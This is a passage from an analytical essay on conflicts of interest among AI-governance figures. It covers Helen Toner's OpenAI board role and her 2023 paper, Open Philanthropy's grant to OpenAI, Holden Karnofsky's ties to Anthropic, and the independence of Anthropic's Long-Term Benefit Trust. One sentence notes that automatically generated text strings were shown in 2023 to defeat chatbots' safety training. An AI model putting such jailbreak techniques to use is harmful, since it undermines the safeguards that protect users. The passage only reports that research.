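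WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the board that replaced Toner's, reached a compatible conclusion in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in his relationship with the directors and a loss of trust. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. In January 2026, Toner gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF much the same explanation, saying that the board could not do its job because it could not trust what Altman told it (SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*).

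The paper played some part in Altman's firing. Toner said on the 2024 podcast that matters came to a head after it was published, though the directors were already talking seriously about firing him (Fortune, 2024). By her account, his response to the paper gave them one more reason to distrust him. Altman also stood to gain if she left. Four of the six directors voted to remove him, and the vote would have tied at three to three if an ally of his had held her seat. Some observers have concluded from this that the paper was a pretext for pushing her out, but the vote count, though it gives Altman a motive, is not evidence of his intent.

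The trial did not resolve the matter either. Musk had accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. The court did not have to decide whether the board was right to fire Altman, let alone whether one of its members should have published a paper.

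### Did the paper breach her duty of loyalty?

Altman's complaint can be turned into a legal argument, which would go roughly as follows:

1. A director must not use an outside position to injure the corporation she serves.
2. The paper injured OpenAI, because criticism from one of its own directors carries unusual weight.
3. Toner published it in pursuit of another interest, her work and reputation as a researcher.
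4. Loyalty to OpenAI includes loyalty to its reputation.
5. So she breached her duty of loyalty.

The principle in the first step is sound, but it usually applies to directors who make a secret profit, take a business opportunity for themselves or give information to a rival. No one has shown that Toner did any of these. She and her colleagues based what they wrote about OpenAI on public events, such as the launch of ChatGPT and the publication of the system card. Delaware law has no general rule against directors publicly criticising their corporation on the basis of public facts.

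Altman was right that her seat gave the criticism extra weight. An official at the Federal Trade Commission might ignore an outsider's claim that OpenAI had helped to start a race to the bottom, but take note of the same claim from one of its directors. But there is no public evidence that the commission or anyone else acted on the paper, and hardly anyone outside the field discussed it until the firing made it famous. A court would also ask what harm she could have expected, when she published it, from a few critical paragraphs in a long paper about governments.

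The third step is the strongest. CSET employed Toner to produce research, the paper was part of that work, and she gained modestly from it professionally. But OpenAI can hardly claim surprise, since it had cited her research when it appointed her. Davis, the philosopher, would allow an organisation to accept a conflict that it understands, and OpenAI had accepted at least part of this one by agreeing to a director who writes about AI safety. Nothing in its announcement shows whether it had also agreed to a director who publicly ranks it below a competitor.

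The argument then depends on the fourth step. Toner was a director of a charity. Her position would have been weak at an ordinary company, whose reputation would have been worth protecting for the stockholders' sake. But OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, described its primary fiduciary duty as a duty to humanity. It also committed the organisation to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building human-level AI first. It would be strange if a director betrayed such an organisation by giving a rival credit for restraint.

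The same dispute came up again during the November crisis. A company lawyer told the directors that they could be in breach of their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart, which Toner described as an attempt to intimidate them (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She answered that OpenAI was an unusual organisation whose nonprofit mission came first, and that the directors had fired Altman to serve that mission.

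She even told OpenAI's executives on a call that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. In *Disappearing Emails*, the blogger ppb1701 connects the remark with the brief merger talks between OpenAI and Anthropic that weekend, and reads it as a defence of merging one company into the other. Press accounts from 2023 suggest she was only disagreeing with an executive who had told the board that letting the company die could not be its duty. Still, anyone who already suspected her of favouring Anthropic would have found the timing hard to ignore.

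Toner has the stronger legal argument. *Oberly* puts charitable goals first among the things directors must advance, and OpenAI defines those goals in its own documents. But directors must still protect assets. A lab needs staff, money and public trust to pursue its mission, so a director who damages them for no good reason also damages the mission. It would also be dangerous if a director could satisfy her duty by sincerely believing that she is helping humanity, because almost any conduct would qualify. A prudent director would have shown the passage to her colleagues before publication, or let Imbrie and Daniels write it.

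So the public record doesn't support a charge of disloyalty, only the milder complaint that she judged her own lab in print when she could have avoided it. She still had a conflict of interest, since readers of the comparison had to rely on someone partly responsible for one of the two companies.

### Did the seat keep her quiet?

Altman thought Toner had written too much about OpenAI, but her readers had more reason to worry that she had written too little, as the launch of ChatGPT shows. According to Robertson and Lopatto, Toner testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. (In Slashdot's account of her deposition, she first learned of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew.) She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

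When she published the paper in October 2023, she had known for almost a year that OpenAI had not told its own board about the launch. The paper discussed that launch and asked whether outsiders can trust what AI companies tell them about safety, so this would have been among the most useful facts in it. Readers did not learn it until she disclosed it on the podcast in 2024, six months after she had left. She may have thought it beside the point, but confidentiality is the more likely explanation. Confidentiality might also account for the word "presumably", unless she really did have to guess why the company she oversaw had done so little testing.

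Her silence about Altman was even more serious. Murdick pointed out to Axios that Altman had often cited the board's power to fire him as a reason for governments to trust OpenAI. In the paper's terms, that is a prominent costly signal. Toner knew better than almost anyone how credible it was, because by her own account she was discussing whether to fire him the month the paper came out. She could not have told readers this without ruining those discussions. As a director she was right to say nothing, but anyone who used the paper to judge OpenAI's promises was relying on an author who privately doubted Altman's honesty.

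The release of GPT-4 in India may be another example. Microsoft tested the model there in its search engine before a joint safety board had approved it, and the release was one of the red flags that led to Altman's firing, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The release was directly relevant to how seriously to take the GPT-4 system card, but if Toner knew about it while working on the paper, she could not have used it.

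None of this is evidence that she slanted what she did write. A director who wanted to please the lab would have left out the comparison with Anthropic. CSET also seems unlikely to have gone easy on OpenAI for her sake. Murdick said he knew nothing about what had happened in OpenAI's boardroom, and a few days after Altman's return he told Axios that people who wanted to maximise profit "definitely have an edge now". But that is only one interview, and nobody has compared CSET's output on OpenAI before, during and after her time on the board. Such a comparison might reveal topics that its staff avoided, although it would be hard to separate the effect of her seat from the enormous growth of interest in OpenAI after ChatGPT.

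Since leaving, Toner has criticised OpenAI freely, whereas many former employees had signed non-disparagement agreements. In 2024 she and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. In 2025, 80,000 Hours asked her about OpenAI's part in a data centre deal with the United Arab Emirates, which the company had called a win for democracy. She answered, "It certainly looks cynical to me." But she also said in the interview that she could not give a fully satisfactory account of the firing, partly because of confidentiality.

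The limits can be hard to detect from outside. In September 2026 a radio host asked Toner, by then CSET's executive director, how seriously OpenAI had taken safety in her experience there. She replied that this wasn't just an OpenAI question and talked about competition across the industry (WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026)). She may well think that competition is the main problem, but a listener can't tell whether she answered generally for that reason or because she wasn't free to discuss OpenAI.

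Toner argues that the dual role made her a better director. She told 80,000 Hours that she was the only board member with strong professional roots outside the West Coast, so she was less exposed if Silicon Valley turned on her. She believes this contributed a lot to the board's ability to make its decision. Her assessment of her own independence deserves some discount, but the reasoning is good. A director whose friends, colleagues and next job all come from the technology industry has a great deal to lose by firing a popular chief executive. A secure post at Georgetown removes much of that pressure, so it may well have strengthened her oversight even though the dual role complicated her research.

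### Tasha McCauley at RAND and GovAI

McCauley cast the same vote and lost her seat in the same settlement, but her dual role was different. She was a technology entrepreneur when she joined OpenAI's board in 2018, and her ties to policy institutes seem to have come later. Press profiles from November 2023, citing her LinkedIn page, described her as an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND, a post she had started earlier that year. If that is right, she held both roles for less than a year. GovAI, which she also advised, became independent three years after she joined the board.

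Who had to deal with the conflict depends on which role came first. OpenAI recruited Toner from a think tank and could have set terms for her research then. McCauley was already an OpenAI director when RAND took her on, so RAND had to decide which projects she should stay away from. How RAND handled this is not public.

McCauley is not known to have published anything about OpenAI in her RAND post, so she never had to choose between candour and discretion in print, as Toner did. That makes it hard to accuse her of disloyalty in the way Toner was accused. She still had a conflict of interest, because an adjunct can comment on colleagues' drafts and an adviser can suggest what an institute should study next. GovAI studied how labs ought to behave while two of OpenAI's directors were advising it. There is no evidence that either of them steered its work. But outsiders cannot examine any advice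 McCauley gave in private the way they could read Toner's paper and argue about whether it was fair.

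## Shared funders, shareholdings and family ties

If McCauley told RAND or GovAI what to study, at least one other person knows she did. Funding and family ties can influence a researcher without anyone advising her or asking for anything. A researcher may soften a paragraph about a lab without noticing, because the foundation that funds her salary also backed the lab or because her husband works there.

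| Channel | Secondary interest | Judgment at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Common funder | The funder's goodwill, and its wish to see earlier grants turn out well | What a think tank studies, and its verdict on a lab that the funder supports |
| Equity | The value of the shares | Which rules to recommend, and how much testing to demand |
| Relative or housemate | Affection, loyalty and household wealth | Grants to that person's lab, oversight of it or research on it |
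| Hope of the next grant | Future income and colleagues' jobs | How hard to criticise a possible donor |
| Unpaid advisory post | Access and standing | Public assessments of the lab |

Anyone who depends on a funder can guess what would please it and act accordingly. But a funder can also influence a field just by choosing whom to support. If a foundation picks the ten applicants out of fifty who already share its views, all ten can write exactly what they believe and the field will still lean the foundation's way. In that case the foundation's own judgment is at risk, so it matters whether the people who choose the grantees have an interest in a lab.

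### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a $30 million grant, split equally over three years. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed money for OpenAI to spend as it liked and a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. He and one other director would jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He expected to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

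Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to get the seat. It thought only a few companies and nonprofits combined top researchers with an explicit aim of building world-changing AI, and it expected close involvement with one of them to teach it about the field and give it some influence. If such AI arrived within twenty years, it reasoned, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on the risks. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but thought their different starting points would make the partnership more productive.

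Near the end of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI $30 million, and these friendships and family ties were secondary interests that could have influenced its judgment of whether that was the best use of the money.

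The advisers' part in the decision is less clear. Open Philanthropy had concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates for a partnership "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted its advisers again while considering the grant. It did not name the advisers who gave those views. The disclosure doesn't establish whether Amodei and Christiano helped to recommend their own employer. It would be reasonable to suspect that they did, but both may have taken no part.

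To its credit, Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties voluntarily. It also counted existing friendships between its staff and OpenAI's as an advantage because they would make communication easier. The friendships probably did help communication, but they also made it harder to judge OpenAI impartially.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the two organisations were mainly seeking validation from each other. Nobody has documented such a motive, but whatever the motive was, such a large public grant gave Open Philanthropy a secondary interest in protecting its own reputation when it judged OpenAI.

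Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but little of the answer is public. One forum user recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing them. If that recollection is right, the confidentiality that came with the seat kept Open Philanthropy from showing that its grant had worked.

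### Karnofsky's route to Anthropic

Daniela Amodei later worked at OpenAI too, from 2018 according to forum users who cited her LinkedIn profile. Karnofsky was a director of OpenAI while it employed both his partner and her brother. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI*, date his time on the board to 2017–2021. The siblings left in late 2020 to found Anthropic with several colleagues.

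The details of Karnofsky's departure rest on weaker evidence. *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, by Loeber, dates his resignation to the autumn of 2021 and gives the reason as a potential conflict with his wife's role at Anthropic. A forum user also recalled Karnofsky giving that reason in an informal discussion. But OpenAI made no announcement at the time, and Loeber relies partly on the disappearance of Karnofsky's name from OpenAI's website between October and November. If he stayed until the autumn, he remained a director for more than half a year after his wife had co-founded a competitor. He may have left earlier, or kept out of some decisions. Loeber also infers, plausibly, that Karnofsky chose Helen Toner to succeed him, because she had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board at about the time he left.

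Karnofsky stayed at Open Philanthropy until April 2024, when he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and that his position had confused people about who made funding decisions, which mattered more because he was married to the president of a major AI company. The move only partly solved this problem, because he kept a seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being.

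A reader asked Karnofsky whether he would reduce the conflict, for instance by converting equity into cash. He answered that his wife did not plan to divest fully. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that selling them would change little because he "could still not claim impartiality when married to the President of a company". He told readers to weigh his conflict for themselves.

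He was right that the marriage would be a conflict even without shares, but the shares make it considerably more severe. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Daniela Amodei held 241,408,940 ordinary shares on 30 September 2026, a figure that may include stock options. iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic*, a Greek news report, estimates that a stake of nearly the same size would be worth about $24 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. She and the other six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though Karnofsky has described her pledge as not legally binding. If she gave away 80% of that stake, the rest would still be worth almost $5 billion.

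The argument about voting rights also looks weaker since Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The seven co-founders now exercise 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share that has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use that share, and could apparently sell ordinary shares without losing that vote.

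At Carnegie, Karnofsky worked on which AI capabilities might cause a catastrophe, how to detect them early and what protections they would need. He wanted companies to commit in advance to pause if their protections fell behind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a framework of this kind, so his research bore directly on his wife's company. He thought the measures he advocated would almost always reduce the value of her equity, if they affected it at all. This is plausible for a pause, but less obviously true for a framework Anthropic had already adopted.

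In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on that policy, as a "member of technical staff" under the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) still described him as an employee in September 2026. His position is now easier to understand, since readers don't expect an employee to be neutral, but his earlier work is harder to assess. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi discusses a list of complaints that includes the policy's third version, which abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Karnofsky had argued for such commitments at Carnegie. There may have been good reasons for the change, whatever part he played in it, but his financial interest makes it harder for outsiders to accept them on trust.

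Others have made the same move with fewer complications. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. At Open Philanthropy, he had led a team that studied how much was at stake with advanced AI. Such moves give the remaining staff former colleagues inside a lab and show them where they might work next.

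### One funder behind a director and her employer

In January 2019, while Karnofsky was an OpenAI director, his organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to launch CSET, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and recommended a further $38.9 million that August, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who founded Open Philanthropy with Karnofsky. CSET called Open Philanthropy its main funder and put its total funding for 2019–2025 at more than $100 million.

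Toner joined OpenAI's board in September 2021, a month after the third grant. Nothing connects the two events, but by then the same funder had backed both the lab she oversaw and the institute that employed her. The funder's co-founder was also the partner of a rival lab's president.

There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy told CSET what to write about labs. It committed most of the funding years in advance, which made it easier for CSET to resist pressure. Murdick, CSET's director, said the arrangement let researchers choose important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables, whereas an institute funded by six-month contracts always has to worry about the next one. Open Philanthropy warned in 2019 that it would reconsider its support if Jason Matheny, the founding director, left, but it still gave more money, through the August grant, after Murdick had replaced him.

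Open Philanthropy's choice of grantee probably mattered more. In 2019 it worried that regulation of AI "could be premature and might be harmful", and that CSET might draw regulators' attention too early. It was reassured that CSET shared its caution. So a funder whose executive director sat on OpenAI's board chose a think tank partly because it would be careful about encouraging regulation of labs. There is no sign that OpenAI prompted this. Many people in the field were wary of early regulation, and Karnofsky later argued that regulation would be necessary. But even if CSET's caution was sincere, it could still affect which policy ideas received $55 million.

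The shared funder complicated both of Toner's roles. When her 2023 paper praised Anthropic's restraint, a suspicious reader could link that praise to her employer's main funder, where the husband of Anthropic's president still worked. Those ties are documented, but nobody has produced evidence that they influenced Toner or her co-authors. A harsh verdict on OpenAI could also have embarrassed the funder, which had committed $30 million to the company, so it's hard to say which way any pressure ran.

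Toner's salary from CSET gave her independence from OpenAI, as she has argued. But outside salaries protect a board less if the same foundation funds several directors' employers. Open Philanthropy funded CSET as well as RAND and GovAI, which McCauley worked for or advised. Two directors from different institutes may therefore be less independent as checks on a chief executive than they appear, because both have reasons to care about the same donor's opinion. No evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy had any part in firing Altman.

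### Dan Hendrycks and Zico Kolter

Equity is one of the easier interests to remove, because its owner can sell it or give it away. In July 2024, Dan Hendrycks announced that he was giving up his stake in Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models and sells tools to secure them. The lobbying arm of his Center for AI Safety was co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm and, later, hire outside auditors. Critics pointed out that the bill could create customers for Gray Swan. Hendrycks denied that money motivated him and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to divest too. California's governor vetoed the bill two months later.

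Divestment ended Hendrycks's financial interest in what the bill required, but he had held the stake while his organisation was promoting the bill. The size of the stake is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the conflict was. There is no evidence that the conflict changed the bill's text. Hendrycks's concern about catastrophic risk was well known before Gray Swan launched.

Hendrycks's advisory posts pay almost nothing. In late 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, which supplies labs with training data and tests, for the same one-dollar salary as at xAI. His remaining secondary interests are access, standing and working relationships. In July 2025, researchers at rival labs criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Hendrycks replied publicly that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The company had not published the results, so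 readers had to trust someone who both led a safety nonprofit and advised the company. He may well have been right, but an independent expert could not have known whether xAI had run the tests, and an ordinary spokesman's word would have carried less weight.

The Center for AI Safety also worked with Scale to create Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions that labs use to compare their models. Hendrycks therefore advises a company, xAI, whose models are compared using his centre's test. There is no evidence that the test favours xAI, and many outside experts contributed its questions, which limits how much one person could bias it.

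Kolter's position at OpenAI gives him more power, because he chairs the committee that can halt the company's releases. He also heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon and co-founded Gray Swan. In 2023, he and other researchers showed that automatically generated strings of text could defeat the safety training of several labs' chatbots. When OpenAI appointed him in 2024, it mentioned his posts as chief technical adviser to Gray Swan and chief expert at Bosch, the German engineering company, but did not give the size of any shareholding.

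Labs are Gray Swan's natural customers, and OpenAI has used Gray Swan's public contests to test models. Kolter's stake could therefore affect his judgment of how much outside testing OpenAI needs and whether to trust Gray Swan's results. It would tend to make him ask for more testing, which may be what a safety committee should do. It would be more troubling if he preferred tests by Gray Swan, which he co-founded, to a competitor's, or if Gray Swan hesitated to embarrass OpenAI because he chairs its safety committee.

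The OpenAI Foundation's annual tax return must report any pay to its directors, but it does not list their investments elsewhere. Kolter has not announced giving up his stake in Gray Swan. Hendrycks gave up his shares over a bill that never became law, whereas Kolter directly oversees a company that buys the kind of service Gray Swan sells.

### The charge against Anthropic's "allies"

In September 2026, conservative outlets accused groups that warn about AI of depending on people with a stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that the company's allies were backing such groups. *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (Townhall, 2026) focused on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It cited METR's links to Christiano and to donors who had also invested in Anthropic, and reported that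 METR denied a conflict of interest. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) made the same accusation against the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places fellows in newsrooms. Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, helps fund Tarbell through his philanthropy.

The writers are hostile to Anthropic and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has many supporters in AI safety. But the argument depends on each of the following links, not on their politics.

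| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic investors fund groups that warn about AI | Documented for Moskovitz and Tarbell |
| The investors still hold valuable stakes | Partly documented, with few figures |
| The warnings make those stakes more valuable | Inferred, and doubtful for some proposals |
| The investors fund the groups for that reason | Inferred, and the early dates count against it |
| The groups adjust their work to suit the investors | Inferred, and METR denies a conflict |

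Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, disclosed in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article examined Anthropic's wealth and connections to effective altruism in some detail, which one would not expect from an outlet protecting its funder's investment. Tarbell's stated policy is that donors have no say in what its journalists report.

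The size of the investors' stakes is harder to establish. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded many AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. The round raised $124 million at a valuation of $623 million, according to the Estonian newspaper report *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (Äripäev, 2025). Its investors would together have bought between 17% and 20% of the company, depending on whether the valuation included the new money. Tallinn's own share is not public, and he told Äripäev that later rounds had diluted it considerably. Press reports in 2025 put Moskovitz's stake at about $500 million and said he was moving it into a nonprofit vehicle. If so, he no longer stands to gain personally, but his philanthropy still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

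Company filings disclose only some shareholdings. A US prospectus generally has to name directors, top executives, anyone selling shares in the offering and holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion when it went public, so a donor could own tens of billions of dollars' worth of its shares without being named.

The third link depends on what a group recommends. Wilcox argues that limits on chip exports and suspicion of openly downloadable models would hurt Anthropic's competitors. He is probably right that some of these policies would favour Anthropic, but a long pause in development would damage the company badly. So a group's tie to an Anthropic investor casts more doubt on its case for restricting open models than on its case for a pause.

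The dates weaken the fourth link. Open Philanthropy was already funding work on AI risk in 2017 and launched CSET in 2019, but Anthropic was founded only in 2021. The donors therefore cannot have started funding this work to raise the value of their Anthropic shares. They more likely invested in Anthropic because they were already worried about AI. The shares could still influence which groups they keep funding, but nobody has compared their grants before and after they invested to see whether critics of Anthropic lost funding.

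When a lab or other donor gives money directly to an advocacy group, it is easier to see what the donor might want from Congress than when the money passes through a foundation. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation. The group's main opponent, Leading the Future, gets money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and several technology investors.

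Expected donations from Anthropic's co-founders and employees may soon matter more than who invested in the company in 2021. Transformer calculated that the co-founders' pledges would be worth $37.8 billion at the company's valuation in early 2026, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, they would be worth about four times as much. Many employees have also promised to donate. Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, publicly discussed the coming donations in December 2025, and a Coefficient Giving employee later urged organisations to prepare for more media attention and to invest in "high-integrity conduct".

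Because of public pledges to donate, even a safety group that has never received money from Anthropic's staff now has a financial reason not to offend them. Outsiders can assess these pledges, unlike a researcher's private hope of a job, but a list of the group's current donors would not reveal this interest.

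## Think-tank leaders on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the company's directors. Since 2023 they have included the heads of RAND, CNAS and the Carnegie Endowment, and a fellow at Brookings. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, and the company presents this as part of what makes them independent. A safety group that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff has a financial interest in the company even if it owns no shares, so the trustees' record is a good test of whether people without equity are independent.

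### How the trust came to elect most of the board

In 2021, Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents. Before the committee was due to elect its first director in 2023, the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. It then amended its charter to create Class T, a class of stock for the trust alone. Class T has no economic rights but lets the trust elect directors. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It now fills four of the board's seven seats.

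Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows to serve an aim rather than particular people, such as a donor's children, as most trusts do. It shares Anthropic's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its lawyers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but they described no such right for the public.

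Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Sitting trustees now elect new ones. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but they don't need their approval. The lawyers describe the one-year terms as a way for trustees to reassess one another often. But short terms also mean that a trustee who annoys her colleagues could lose her seat within a year. US federal judges, by contrast, serve for life so that nobody can punish an unpopular ruling by refusing to renew them.

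Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need for the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect a customer's confidential data. It must also notify the trustees of certain actions. As loops reads the charter, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure that its leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks and not just to be first to market. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that the company's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who feared a dangerous release would therefore have to persuade the executives, or help to replace directors until the board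 stopped it. The board's power to do so is also uncertain. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate for the company to defer to its board on such a decision.

Directors appointed by the trust first became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the company announced that Vas Narasimhan was joining. They lost that majority about five weeks later, in May, when Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had appointed two years earlier, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by early October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. As loops reads the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. The trustees therefore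 went several months without using their power to fill the seat, though they may have been looking for the right person, and their three directors may not vote as a bloc anyway.

### Who can overrule the trustees

When Anthropic announced the trust, it disclosed a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. Anthropic gave no percentages and did not publish the trust agreement.

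Critics objected that such a provision could weaken the trustees even if nobody ever used it. A trustee who knows that investors can abolish her powers has a reason to avoid decisions they would hate, such as delaying a profitable model by a year. Anthropic had already said that the trust was an experiment and that few people get such things right on the first try. It had a point, because a trust that nobody could change would give five people, who choose their own successors, permanent control over most of the board.

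Later documents only partly resolve the objection. Loops read the charter in October 2026 and found nothing in it that would let stockholders override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, and added that a separate voting agreement might restrict whom the trust can appoint. Neither agreement has been published.

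Anthropic (2026) filed publicly for its stock offering on 26 October. Besides the co-founders' 50.1% vote, the prospectus sets up another special class of stock, Class E, which lets the other employees vote only on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker says, more cautiously, that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

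If Mowshowitz is right, the final say now lies mainly with insiders. This helps with the original worry, because an outside investor who resents a costly delay can't abolish the trust without them. But the trustees then depend on the goodwill of people whom their directors are supposed to supervise. Those people hold a lot of equity. Financial Express lists a holding about as large as Daniela Amodei's for each of the other six co-founders. So although the trustees own no equity themselves, people whose wealth depends on the share price could still take away their powers.

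The founders' control can end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if the company that holds their special share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row. After the transition, their share and the employees' special stock disappear without compensation. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, so the choice of trustees may matter far more in ten years than it does now.

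### What a trustee without shares can still gain or lose

A trustee who holds no shares can back a long delay to a new model without losing money if the share price falls. This makes her more independent, and at Anthropic's valuation it could matter more than any other safeguard. But several of the secondary interests that can sway a researcher remain.

| Interest | What the ban on shares leaves in place |
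|---|---|
| Fees | A company can still pay a trustee, who could lose the fee if she left |
| Access | Trustees can get information and meetings that other policy researchers can't |
| Reputation | They share the credit if Anthropic does well and the blame if it causes harm |
| Loyalty | They get to know the executives, who gave their views on the appointment |
| Future employment | Anthropic can offer a trustee a job |
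| Home institute's funding | The company, its staff or its shareholders can donate to a trustee's employer |

Anthropic has announced that trustees have no financial stake in the company, but not whether it pays them. Most people would not worry much about a modest fixed fee, since its value would not rise with the share price. A fee might even help, because an unpaid trustee has to rely on another employer, which may want something from the lab.

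The last row of the table has become more important. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which would donate to philanthropic organisations and might also help people who had lost their jobs to AI, according to Kahn. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $75 billion. CSET raised a little over $100 million in seven years. The fund is separate from the trust, and nobody has reported a plan for it to support a trustee's institute. But the fund's value depends on Anthropic's success, so an institute that hopes for a grant has an interest in the share price, even if its chief executive owns no shares.

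Some interests other than equity could make a trustee stricter with Anthropic. A trustee who expects to be blamed for a disaster has a good reason to demand more testing, and one from a respected institute may care more about her reputation there than about pleasing the company.

How trustees are selected may matter as much as their incentives. Frazier called the choice of five people to oversee such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement in choosing the first trustees might help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. New trustees have tended to praise the company when they join. Richard Fontaine said that his conversations with the Amodeis and the trust had made clear that Anthropic "takes these challenges seriously", while Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar credited its leaders with "a genuine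 commitment" to thinking about AI's effects on society. Both probably meant it, and someone who thought the opposite would have been unlikely to join, but public praise is awkward to take back.

In 2023, OpenAI's independent directors owned no equity and were willing to fire a chief executive whose company was about to become far more valuable. Directors with large shareholdings might not have done that. Yet one of the independent directors, Helen Toner, still had a conflict of interest when she wrote about OpenAI. Anthropic's prospectus uses the phrase "financially disinterested", which is a fair description of someone who owns no shares and whose employer wants nothing from the company, but a ban on shares cannot establish the much larger claim that someone is independent.

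### Why Matheny left and Fontaine stayed

Jason Matheny was chief executive of RAND when Anthropic named him as a trustee in September 2023. He left the trust that December, though nobody had accused him of favouring Anthropic. Anthropic later said he wanted to pre-empt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work.

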